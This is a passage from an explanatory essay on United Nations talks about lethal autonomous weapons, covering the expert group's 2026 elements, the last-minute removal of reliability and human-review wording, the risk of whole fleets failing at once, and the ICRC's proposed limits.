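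Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. An expert group's 2023 report recommended limits on types of target and on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. On 4 September 2026 the same group agreed on elements for a possible agreement. In a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair says they cover human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and responsibility for its use. He says people must also be able to understand a weapon's expected effects in different circumstances. His summary includes no rule about simultaneous failure, though a government could treat such a failure as a risk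 to reduce.

The group cut some of the text on its last day. Tan cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats had the group remove requirements for weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable" and for people to review AI-chosen targets before a strike. Austria's delegate complained in the United Nations meeting, without naming any country, that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

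Losing the word "reliable" matters least for correlated failure, because a reliable fleet can still fail all at once. The word "predictable" would have been more useful, since a commander who knows that lorries carrying pipes confuse the weapons can keep the weapons off farm roads in spring. Human review of targets would have helped as long as there were enough reviewers.

Rules written for a weapon system can easily fail to cover a fleet. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". A swarm whose members choose targets together might count as one system under this wording, so a reviewer would have to consider its failure as a whole. A thousand machines that work separately would probably count as a thousand systems, even though one fault could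 affect them all.

Before the group's final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) asked in a working paper for stronger limits in any future treaty. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. These limits would reduce the harm from many faults, but they would not protect the pipe lorry, which the weapons attack because they misclassify it as a launcher.

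The agreed elements are not binding. At another United Nations meeting, Turkey put on record its understanding that they create no new legal obligations. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that in November the treaty's members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. For now, each government decides how many identical machines to send out at once and how many people will watch them.
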